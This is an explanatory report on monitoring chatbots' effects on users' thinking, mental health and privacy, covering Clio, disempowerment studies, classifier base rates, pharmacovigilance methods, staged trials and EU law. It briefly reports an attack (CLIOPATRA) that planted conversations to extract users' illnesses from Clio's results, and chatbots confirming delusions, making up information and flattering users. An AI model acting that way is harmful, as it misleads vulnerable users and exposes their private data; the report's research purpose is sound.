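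A survey would have the same problem. Suppose 70% of people object to the sale of their chats in 2026 and 40% object in 2036, while companies sell the same number of chats. If a sale counts as a violation only when the person whose chats are sold objects, the number of violations falls by 43% although no company has behaved any better.

Companies can influence the behaviour that people later cite as a norm. *Silent Listeners* (Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti, 2013) followed 5,076 Facebook users from 2005 to 2011. At first the users made less and less of their personal information public. Around the end of 2009, Facebook changed its settings and interface, and the trend partly reversed. A few weeks after the change, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said that people had become comfortable sharing more and that the social norm had evolved. The study also found that users shared more with their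 Facebook friends over the period, and therefore with Facebook itself. The researchers could see these changes in sharing only because they had started collecting profiles in 2005.

They could treat chatbots in the same way by recording now which uses of a conversation people accept, and judging later practices against both those answers and current opinion. The old answers would not always be the better standard, because people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds. For example, patients might come to accept that hospitals study anonymised chats after seeing that this improves treatment. A survey that also asked why people had changed their minds could help separate such cases from resignation, though people who have grown used to something often can't say when they stopped objecting.

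## Reading the records of conversations with AI

A stored conversation contains exactly what the user typed and what the chatbot replied, whereas surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. AI companies hold too many of these records for their staff to read them all, and many users would object if they tried. Companies therefore have AI models read the conversations and show researchers only totals and summaries.

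### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the best-documented system of this kind. Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its chatbot, Claude, and now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. Clio draws a random sample, such as a million conversations from one week. Sampling from Claude's replies instead of from whole conversations gives long conversations more weight.
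2. It extracts features, called facets, from each conversation. A program counts the messages, and a small language model answers questions such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
3. It groups similar conversations. One model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into groups, often thousands of them.
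4. A larger model reads some of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Clio removes groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that could identify a person or a small organisation.

An analyst can then see, for instance, that people often ask Claude to interpret their dreams, and which languages they use, without reading anyone's description of a dream. Analysing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 in 2024.

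Clio is good at identifying topics. When Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 invented conversations, it assigned 94% of them to the right one of 20 subjects. That result is only weak evidence of how well it answers harder questions, such as whether Claude flattered the user. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original tests did not cover judgements of Claude's behaviour or a user's feelings. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. Anthropic therefore advises against using the size of a group of conversations to estimate how common a harm is.

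### How well Clio protects privacy

The second, fourth and fifth steps protect privacy. To test them, Tamkin and colleagues had an AI model rate text from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (entirely general). In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries of single conversations. No group description scored below 4. The rating model had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. But AI models both wrote and rated the descriptions, so they could all miss the same kind of clue to someone's identity.

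The test also assumed that nobody was trying to defeat the system. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio they had loaded with invented medical chats. An attacker who knew a little about a user and planted conversations in the data could learn that user's illness in up to 65% of cases.

Anthropic considers such an attack impractical, because an outsider would not know when to plant the conversations and few of the planted ones would end up in the random sample. It also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from real Clio results, and they failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not rule out their attack, since outside researchers who help design a study might know enough to carry it out. The audit is fairly good evidence that someone who only reads the published results cannot identify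 users, but much weaker evidence about someone who can influence what goes into them.

Anthropic also uses Clio to find people who break its rules. Tamkin and colleagues explain that these safety runs skip the minimum group sizes and the final check, and that a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. The privacy tests do not apply to these runs.

### Conversations that may weaken a user's judgement

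*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio's methods to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs of "situational disempowerment". The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

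| Type of potential | An example of a severe case | Share of conversations rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% |
| Value judgement distortion | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Action distortion | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |

Severe reality distortion appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. The category also includes cases in which Claude made up information, so it is not a count of delusions. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

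Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that conflicted with their values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

These rates are rough. The rating model came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe ones.

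It is also unclear whether the problem is growing. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But as Claude got better at simple tasks, people may have had fewer failures to complain about, so personal conversations may have become a larger share of those rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential, so a company that relied on such ratings could miss the problem or, as happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, make it worse.

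### Signs of psychosis or mania

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company also found explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of weekly users, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in another 0.15%, with some overlap between the groups. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's chief executive, which would make 0.07% about 560,000 people.

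Some people in any large population have psychosis or mania, and OpenAI gives no rate for similar people who don't use ChatGPT, so the figure does not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. OpenAI also cautions that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve, and that small differences in measurement matter a lot when the signs are so rare.

Records are better evidence of how a chatbot responds to such users, because they include its replies. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. But what counts as unsatisfactory is partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

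### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a worrying pattern is present in one of every 1,000 conversations. A classifier, a model that sorts conversations into categories, catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. In a million conversations, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern present | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
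| Pattern absent | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are right, or about 8%. The classifier is fairly accurate, but ordinary conversations are so much more common that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the real cases. A company that sent a warning to every flagged user would send about 11 unnecessary warnings for each one that was needed.

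The company can still estimate how common the pattern is, even without knowing which flags are right. If *f* is the share of conversations that the classifier flags, *s* the share of real cases it catches and *e* the share of other conversations it wrongly flags, then the prevalence *p* is:

*p* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

Here that gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), which is 0.001, or one in 1,000.

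A small mistake in the assumed error rates can make the estimate very wrong. If the classifier flags 0.9% of ordinary conversations but the company believes it flags 1%, the true prevalence is about 2.1 in 1,000, more than twice the estimate. Measuring the false-flag rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 reliably labeled ordinary conversations, and that would still not be precise enough.

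Having people check a random sample of the flagged conversations is much more efficient. If they checked 1,000 and found that 83 were flagged correctly, the company could estimate the prevalence at roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in 1,000, provided the classifier catches 90% of cases. But those people would have to read 1,000 private conversations, more than 900 of which did not contain the pattern.

Trends are hard to detect for the same reason. If the pattern became twice as common, the number of flags would rise by only about 8%. A product update that raised the false-flag rate from 1% to 1.1% would increase flags slightly more. A rise in flags is therefore a reason to investigate, but confirming a real harm requires other evidence.

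The rates in *Who's in Charge?* are low enough for rating mistakes to matter. If the rating model wrongly gave a severe rating for reality distortion to one ordinary conversation in 2,000, mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076% rate.

### Combining records with surveys and a trial

Researchers can learn more from records if they also ask users how they are doing. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that did this. Automated classifiers labelled over 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness or dependence on ChatGPT, without anyone reading them. The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months, and linked 4,076 survey responses to the respondents' use of ChatGPT.

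A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. The classifiers' labels correlated with the survey answers, which is some evidence that the classifiers detected something users recognised in themselves. But people chose whether to answer the survey, and it appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although voice mode had at first been available only on phones.

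The project also included a randomised trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

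People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, after adjustment for how long they used it. That adjustment weakens the comparison because the engaging voice itself led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Someone who used text for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, and may have differed in other ways from a typical user of the engaging voice, who spent about as long.

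Participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialised less and showed more dependence. They chose how much to use it, so this finding has the same problem as the Gallup survey's link between AI friends and loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain these changes.

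Combining a trial with conversation records is still more promising than using records alone. Phang and colleagues also ran their classifiers on the trial's 31,857 conversations, so they could compare what participants said to ChatGPT with how those participants were doing. If a label reliably predicted a bad outcome in a trial, a company would have a better reason to watch for it among millions of users. This trial did not measure skill or judgement, but another could use the same design and end with a test that participants take without AI.

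### What the records leave out

A company does not see what happens after a user closes the chat. A man who sends a break-up message that Claude wrote may regret it for years without telling Claude. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if a user expressed it in the same conversation, so they think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low. Classifier errors could instead make the figures too high.

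The records also exclude everyone who doesn't use the product. If people's arguments become more alike across a whole country, a company can see this in its users' messages but has no messages from non-users to compare them with. Its records of its own users are incomplete too, because many people use several chatbots. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 35% of participants already used assistants other than ChatGPT more than a few times a week. If a student stops asking Claude for essays, she may have learned to write them herself or switched to Gemini.

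For research on cognition, the most serious gap in conversation records is that they do not show lasting changes in ability. A programmer who asks for finished code every day may have forgotten how to write it, or he may just be busy. His requests would look the same either way, and only testing him without AI could show the difference. Sharma and colleagues deliberately do not count a lost skill as disempowerment unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their own values, so the low rates of disempowerment they report are not evidence that deskilling is rare.

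### Following people without exposing them

Researchers have to follow the same person over time to find out whether her thinking has changed. That requires a long record of what she asked, believed and struggled with, the kind of record privacy rules try to prevent companies from keeping.

Privacy protections limit what Anthropic's research can reveal about how individuals use AI. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Clio never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. Privacy restrictions meant that Sharma and colleagues had to examine each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether, for example, 20 worrying conversations came from 20 people or from one person in a crisis. They also had to use rated conversations to study trends, because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time.

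As a compromise, OpenAI linked conversations to user identifiers but stored only the classifiers' labels for the study. This is much safer than keeping the text, but the labels are sensitive too. A table showing that a user became lonely in March and dependent on a chatbot by May would interest an insurer or an abusive partner. Such records can also pass to a new owner, as the planned sale of Character.AI showed. Removing names would not fully protect people either, because five yes-or-no labels, recorded monthly for three months, have 32,768 possible combinations. Most users would probably have "no" almost everywhere, so users with many "yes" labels, who have the most to hide, would stand out.

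Aggregation, Clio's approach, reduces this risk by publishing only group results. It can also show change over time if the company itself links each pupil's conversations. For example, the company could report how many of the pupils who asked mainly for hints in September were asking mainly for full answers by June. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to results, works well for such counts. With an *ε* of 1, the noise would typically change a count of 100,000 people by about one person. Differential privacy is harder to apply to the written descriptions that Clio produces. To measure change over the year, the company would still have to keep each pupil's history from September to June, so aggregation protects pupils from readers of the results but not from a leak, a court order or a sale.

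Secure research access lets outside researchers investigate their own questions without taking the data with them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the non-profit METR each used Clio to study about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that people kept control of the work's direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations. Anthropic could not veto inconvenient findings, but the researchers saw only aggregated results that its staff had reviewed.

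The pilot was slow and expensive, and mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could compare the results with the original conversations. The researchers practised on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's data. Anthropic removed the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had caused the model to answer incorrectly. Letting approved researchers read a small sample inside a secure system would help catch such errors, but it would reduce the privacy of the people in the sample. The pilot also did not follow individuals. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis if it supported studies that did, because that analysis relies on each study using a separate random sample.

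In consented data donation, people choose to give researchers their own records. This is probably the best option for studying cognition, because donors can also agree to take tests without AI and to share their history from every chatbot they use. Testing a few thousand donors once a year could provide evidence on skill that a billion anonymous conversations could not. Anthropic already does something more limited in its interview studies. It says it may combine participants' answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and may compare the answers of those who take part more than once.

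Donors are unlikely to be typical users. Someone who is ashamed of how much she relies on a chatbot may not volunteer, and people who do volunteer may behave differently because they know researchers will read their chats. Researchers could compare donors with aggregated figures for all users to see how unusual the donors are, at least in the ways the records capture. A donor also cannot consent for the other people in her chats, so researchers would need to remove those people from the record.

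## How continuous monitoring could detect and confirm a harm

Researchers could recruit a group of people to share their chat histories and take regular tests. The group would be most useful if recruited before a product came out, because researchers could then compare later results with earlier ones. Recruiting the group is part of the first of seven steps in a full monitoring programme. Researchers use the programme to look for signals, which are patterns in the data that suggest a harm but do not yet show its cause.

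| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record a baseline | Tests, surveys and checks of data flows | Skills, habits and privacy before the product | People already use similar products |
| 2. Release in stages | Users, schools or regions in random order | Groups that differ only in when they get the product | People who are waiting use a rival product |
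| 3. Watch several sources | Reports of harm, usage records, repeated tests and surveys | Results to compare with the baseline | Each source misses some people |
| 4. Detect a signal | Those results and a threshold set in advance | A short list of possible harms | Chance produces a false alarm, or all products share the harm |
| 5. Test the cause | One possible harm and a randomised comparison | An estimate of the product's effect | The trial is too small or too short |
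| 6. Change the product or its use | The estimate and a rule for acting on it | A new version, a warning or a restriction | Nobody has the power or the incentive to act |
| 7. Measure again | The same tests, after the change | Evidence on whether the change worked | Users have switched to another product |

A company that doesn't collect baseline data at the start can't collect it later. To show in 2029 that its tutor has not weakened pupils' algebra, for example, it will need records from the first day of which pupils had the tutor, which version they had and whether they asked for hints or answers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* therefore recommends starting from the claim someone will later want to make. Before release, the developer would write an "evaluation contract" that sets out which outcome would support the claim, who counts as exposed to the product and whom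 to compare them with. The proposal is conceptual and draws on experience with self-driving cars, so nobody has shown how well it works for chatbots.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that the results should also change how developers test the next version. If years of monitoring showed that a certain kind of hint helps pupils learn, developers could spend an afternoon before each later release checking for that kind of hint with simulated pupils. The paper also warns that the data is often split between organisations. With an AI tutor, for example, the school has the exam results and the company has the conversations.

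### How regulators watch medicines

Proposals for monitoring AI often borrow from pharmacovigilance, the surveillance of medicines after approval. Regulators collect reports of suspected side effects, but they usually don't know how many people took the medicine without problems, so they compare the reports with each other.

Britain's medicines regulator does this with the proportional reporting ratio, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. The ratio compares the share of one product's reports that mention a certain harm with the share for all other products. Suppose a regulator collected complaints about chatbots in the same way and wanted to know whether product A was linked to delusions:

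| | Mentions delusions | Does not mention them | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | *a* = 30 | *b* = 970 | 1,000 |
| Other products | *c* = 100 | *d* = 9,900 | 10,000 |

The ratio is

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 3% / 1% = 3

To get a 95% interval, analysts multiply and divide the ratio by *e*^(1.96*s*), where *s* is the standard error of its logarithm:

*s* = √(1/*a* − 1/(*a* + *b*) + 1/*c* − 1/(*c* + *d*))

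Here *s* is about 0.21 and the interval runs from 2.0 to 4.5. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* lists the usual criteria for a signal: a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports of the harm, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance, and here it is about 31. Delusions would therefore count as a signal for product A.

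### Why a ratio of reports is not a rate of harm

A ratio of 3 does not mean that product A is three times as dangerous. Suppose A has 10 million users and the other products together also have 10 million. Then three in every million of A's users reported delusions, compared with ten in every million users of the other products. Delusions make up a larger share of A's complaints only because its users complain less about everything else. If the company fixed a billing fault that caused 500 of A's complaints, the ratio would double to 6, although nobody's risk of delusions had changed.

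A ratio can also miss a harm. If every chatbot weakens its users' writing by the same amount, complaints about writing will probably make up a similar share of the reports on each product, and the ratio will be close to 1. This is a serious limitation for research on cognition, where the main worry is about something most chatbots do. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* explains that even for medicines, these ratios can only generate hypotheses. Other studies have to estimate the risk and establish the cause.

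Public databases of AI incidents also lack a denominator. One of them, the AI Incident Database, mostly records incidents that reached the press. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with better data from California, which requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their collisions and mileage. The monthly counts from the database and the collision reports had a correlation of only 0.12. When each source was used to sort months into phases, such as "rapid expansion", the two agreed for 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

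People still treat incident databases as measurements. Abraham and colleagues describe an informal blog post about deepfake fraud that the AI Incident Database published. Four days later, a Guardian headline called the post a "study". *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes. A single record can also represent either one victim or a large attack.

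Reports are more useful for discovering what might be going wrong. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examines 185 accounts of mental health harms that people linked to chatbots. Because these people chose to come forward, the study can't show how common the harms are or whether chatbots caused them, and was not meant to. It can help clinicians decide what to ask about. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes a permanent channel for such accounts, modelled on Britain's Yellow Card scheme for side effects of medicines, and recommends that developers make reporting easy for families as well as users.

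A report needs enough detail for someone to reconstruct what happened. For failures of AI in hospitals, *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) recommends recording the model's version and settings, how staff actually used it, and whether logs exist. It also recommends considering whether existing monitoring should have caught the failure. The version matters especially for chatbots, because an investigator who tries to reproduce a bad reply a month later may be testing a different model.

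To turn reports into a rate, analysts also have to estimate how much people used the product. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) suggests starting with a narrow question that specifies a group of people, their opportunity to come to harm, the harmful event and the period. For example, an analyst might ask whether 13- to 17-year-olds who used AI companions had more psychiatric emergencies per user in 2027 than in 2026. The analyst then compares both harm and use between the two periods. If the data are too poor, the answer is "unclassifiable", which at least shows what data are missing. The paper acknowledges that reports from individuals can't capture some harms at all.

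### Checking the data again and again

Continuous monitoring makes false alarms more likely because every test can produce one by chance. If nothing is wrong and a regulator tests fresh data every week for a year at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. If the regulator instead retests all the data collected so far, the chance rises more slowly because successive tests share most of their data, but it still rises with each test.

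The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of planned tests. That doesn't suit monitoring with no planned end, so *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses methods that stay valid however often someone checks the data. One of them works like a series of bets. A regulator starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from a particular group. The regulator can expect to make money only if that group is over-represented. If the group isn't, the chance of the total ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however many reports arrive. The regulator can therefore update the total after every report and raise the alarm at $20. If it tracks 29 groups at once and accepts a 10% chance of any false alarm, the threshold for each group is $290.

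Dai and colleagues tried this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They looked for groups that made up more than twice their expected share of the reports. The test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later research confirmed that young men were at higher risk. But the researchers ran the test years afterwards and already knew which side effect to look for, whereas a regulator monitoring a new AI product might be watching for dozens of possible harms.

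A group can also be over-represented in reports because its members report more readily. Suppose teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users but account for 25% of the reports of a harm, or 2.5 times their share. If they produce at most 1.5 times as many reports per case of harm as the average user, their risk is at least 2.5/1.5, or about 1.7 times the average. To calculate this, the company must know how many of its users are teenagers, which is difficult if children lie about their age.

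### Finding the cause after release

To find out whether a product causes a harm, someone has to vary access to the product at random. A company can still do this after release and choose among several designs depending on what it wants to know.

A company can measure the effect of having a product or feature at all by delaying access for a random group of users. Suppose a company with 20 million users gives a new memory feature to a random 95% of them and makes the others wait a year. The million people who wait form a far larger comparison group than any trial before release could recruit. The group would be large enough to detect a doubling of a harm that normally affects one person in 10,000 each year, if the company can find out who was harmed. Companies often start gradual releases with volunteers, who already differ from other users, so these releases don't provide a fair comparison.

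Switching features on and off at random shows which part of a product is causing a harm. Companies already run such tests, but they usually last days or weeks and measure outcomes such as whether users come back. OpenAI's tests of its flattering GPT-4o update had good results for similar reasons. A useful test of effects on thinking would last months and end with a task that people do without AI.

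A company can't force anyone to use a feature, so it may have to randomise who is offered it. If 40% of people accept the offer and nobody else has access, the average difference between the groups is only 0.4 times the effect on those who accept. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so the trial needs 1/0.4², or about six times, as many people as one in which everyone accepts.

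Releasing a product school by school or region by region also lets researchers measure effects on people who don't use it. For example, 120 schools could start using an AI tutor in random order, 30 at a time and one term apart. After three terms, researchers could compare the first 30 schools with the last 30, which would not have started yet. Once the last schools start, there are none without the tutor left to compare, so detecting slower effects requires a longer delay.

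Some AI safety researchers want developers to study chatbots' effects on mental health in this gradual way, as in clinical trials. If a company decides in advance which result would end the delay, it is harder for it to stop as soon as the numbers look favourable.

### A panel tested without AI

People may not notice that they are gradually losing a skill, so few will report it. Testing the same people regularly could detect the loss. Researchers might recruit 10,000 people of different ages and test them without AI every six months, on tasks such as following a long argument, solving algebra problems and finding mistakes in a text. With consent, they would also record how each person used AI.

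Someone would have to supervise the tests, because in earlier experiments up to a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Panel members would also get better at the tests through practice, which could hide a loss. New members should therefore join in every round so that researchers can compare first-time test takers with returning ones. Members who depend most on AI may find the tests unpleasant and drop out, so researchers would need to check whether those who left had been doing worse.

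If scores in successive rounds have a correlation of 0.8, a panel of this size could detect a change in the average score as small as about 0.02 standard deviations. But it would be poor at identifying the cause, which could be AI, new school textbooks or everyone being six months older.

Suppose a company adds a button to its maths tutor that shows the full solution to a problem. A year later, the panel members who press it most have fallen 0.3 standard deviations behind other pupils who had similar algebra scores before the button existed. This may be a sign that the button harms learning, but the gap could also exist because pupils who had lost interest in maths pressed the button more.

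The company recruits 4,000 pupils. A random half keep the button, and the others get a version that shows the solution only after they have tried the problem. At the end of term, everyone takes a supervised exam without AI. Pupils who had to try first score 0.12 standard deviations higher, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.18. The button therefore lowers exam scores compared with having to try first, though the effect is smaller than the gap in the panel.

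The whole interval is above 0.05, the threshold at which the company had agreed to act, so it makes the new version standard in schools. It then monitors the panel for another year. If the same pupils keep falling behind, they may be getting full solutions from a different chatbot, in which case no further change to this tutor will help them.

### Planted records, audits and surveys

People often don't know about privacy harms either, but researchers can plant test records and trace them. Each record belongs to an invented user whose email address appears nowhere else. If this user tells a chatbot that she has diabetes and an advertisement for glucose meters then arrives at that address, the information has almost certainly leaked.

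If no message arrives, that is much weaker evidence. Suppose a company leaks 1% of its records, and 5% of the leaked records lead to a message that researchers can see. Each planted record then has a one in 2,000 chance of revealing the leak, so researchers need about 6,000 planted records for a 95% chance of detecting it. Planted records also wouldn't reveal an employee who reads chats out of curiosity, or an insurer that buys them to set its prices.

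Audits of data flows cover some of these gaps. Auditors trace which information leaves the product, who receives it and on what terms, then compare this with what users had reason to expect. Researchers also survey users every year, asking the same questions about what they have told chatbots and who they think can read it.

Suppose a company adds a shopping assistant to its chatbot. Researchers create 2,000 invented users who mention diabetes, and the company turns the assistant on for a random half of them. Within three months, 14 of the users with the assistant receive advertisements for glucose meters, and none of the others do. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 8,000 times. Because the users were assigned at random, the same comparison both detects the possible harm and tests whether the assistant caused it.

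Auditors then look at what the assistant sends out and find that it passes the user's whole message to a retailer when the product's name would have been enough. The company fixes this, asks the retailer to delete the messages and tells the affected users. Because advertisers already have the old addresses, researchers plant new records to check the fix.

In the next survey, fewer people say they discuss their health with the chatbot. Researchers ask those who stopped why they did, in case some are no longer asking questions they need to ask.

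### How far the comparison with medicines holds

Monitoring has to record what people hand over to AI as well as how often they use it. Unlike a medicine, a chatbot has no fixed dose, and minutes of use are a poor substitute for one. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, notes that two people can each use AI ten times, one to polish her wording and the other to get his central argument. Ru's paper is theoretical, but the experiments with tutors also suggest that the kind of help matters.

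Companies keep updating their chatbots. To isolate the effect of the updates, a company could keep one version unchanged for a random group of users and compare that group with everyone else. It would still have to give the group urgent security fixes, and some people would resent using an outdated product.

Chatbots also have many more uses than most medicines, so analysts need to look at uses and groups of users separately. Ten versions, 20 uses, six age groups and five outcomes would give them 6,000 comparisons. At the 5% significance level, about 300 of these would be false alarms if the product did no harm. Dividing the 5% threshold by 6,000 solves this, but each comparison then needs about 3.6 times as many people. That is feasible with the usage records of millions of people but not with a panel of 10,000.

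The comparison with medicines works best for sudden, noticeable harms. A delusion or a leaked chat, like a rash, can usually be dated, and someone usually notices it. Researchers can still look for a signal and then test its cause when the harm is a slow loss of skill, but because that loss has no clear date and no one notices it, the signal has to come from repeated measurement instead of reports.

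### Current proposals and their gaps

Williams and Scurrell (2026) propose in *The Watchtower Imperative* that independent evaluators test AI products with simulated users and human experts, then monitor them continuously after release. The monitoring would use a separate baseline for each of six stages of life. A rise in conversation length could be harmless among adults but a sign of dependence among teenagers, and an average over all users would hide the difference. Evaluators would choose which findings to pass on to regulators by how severe they are and how vulnerable the users are, not by the number of reports.

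To detect deskilling, the framework rightly calls for tracking how well young adults, who are still learning their professions, do tasks unaided. But it does not provide a test for this, and Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that their measures still need validation. They also offer no way to separate AI's effects from those of schooling, income or generation. They would judge a monitoring programme by its coverage, meaning the share of combinations of life stage and risk that have a test, a baseline and a threshold for action, so a programme could reach full coverage even if its tests measured the wrong thing.

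*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the American standards agency NIST, surveys the problems with monitoring but does not offer a plan. NIST researchers held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers for the survey. They divide monitoring into six areas: whether the system works, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale impacts.

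Many of the gaps they found affect the steps in the table. Developers lack agreed baselines and thresholds, and tracking a system's performance over a long period is expensive. Researchers know too little about how people and AI systems change each other's behaviour. One workshop participant expected only "people who are unhappy" to answer pop-up surveys, so these may not be an easy remedy. Rao and colleagues also cite a concern that incident reports may miss a harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single report shows it.

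Rao and colleagues limited their report to AI systems and the parts that interact with them directly, and left out indicators for society as a whole. A company could therefore monitor everything in the report's scope without looking at national reading scores. They discuss privacy mainly as something that monitoring might violate, and say much less about how to monitor privacy.

These proposals leave open how to act before the final results arrive. Vadlamani and colleagues suggest auditing a released system by continuously estimating the risk that it is breaking a stated limit. A school authority might set the limit for an AI tutor at a loss of 0.1 standard deviations in pupils' unassisted maths scores. After one year, the estimated chance that the tutor exceeds this limit might be 60%, with the decisive exams still three years away. The authority would have to decide beforehand whether,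 at 60%, it would withdraw the tutor, restrict it to hints, or keep it and test more pupils.

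## Who must monitor, and who can see the data

A school authority can act on an estimate of harm only if somebody produces one. As of December 2026, hardly any law requires anyone to monitor for slow effects on thinking. The law covers secondary use of personal data better, but it relies heavily on companies to assess themselves.

### The duties in force

The most relevant laws are in the European Union (EU) and a few American states:

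| Law | When it applies | Would it catch a slow loss of skill? | Would it catch secondary use of chats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 for education and hiring | Very unlikely | Only in some serious cases |
| EU code of practice, most capable models | Since August 2025, for companies that signed | Only if the company decides the risk is systemic | Only if the company decides the risk is systemic |
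| EU Digital Services Act | Four months after the EU designates a service | Possibly | Partly |
| EU data protection law | Since May 2018 | No | Yes, if the company has planned the use and assesses it honestly |
| California's companion chatbot law | Since January 2026, with annual reports from July 2027 | No | No |

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that marks exams or ranks job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, a company that provides such a system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. If a school used AI to mark essays, the company would have to check whether the marks were becoming less accurate, but not whether the pupils were becoming worse writers. The oversight requirements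 mention people's tendency to rely too much on AI, so teachers who approved every mark without checking it might count as a problem. An ordinary chatbot does not count as high-risk just because pupils use it for homework.

The rules for education and hiring were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The monitoring duty can hardly take effect earlier, because the rules that define a high-risk system start on the same dates. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An AI examiner sold to a private school in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from a duty that would apply to the same product sold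 a month later. Frequent updates may end many of these exemptions, depending on which changes count as significant.

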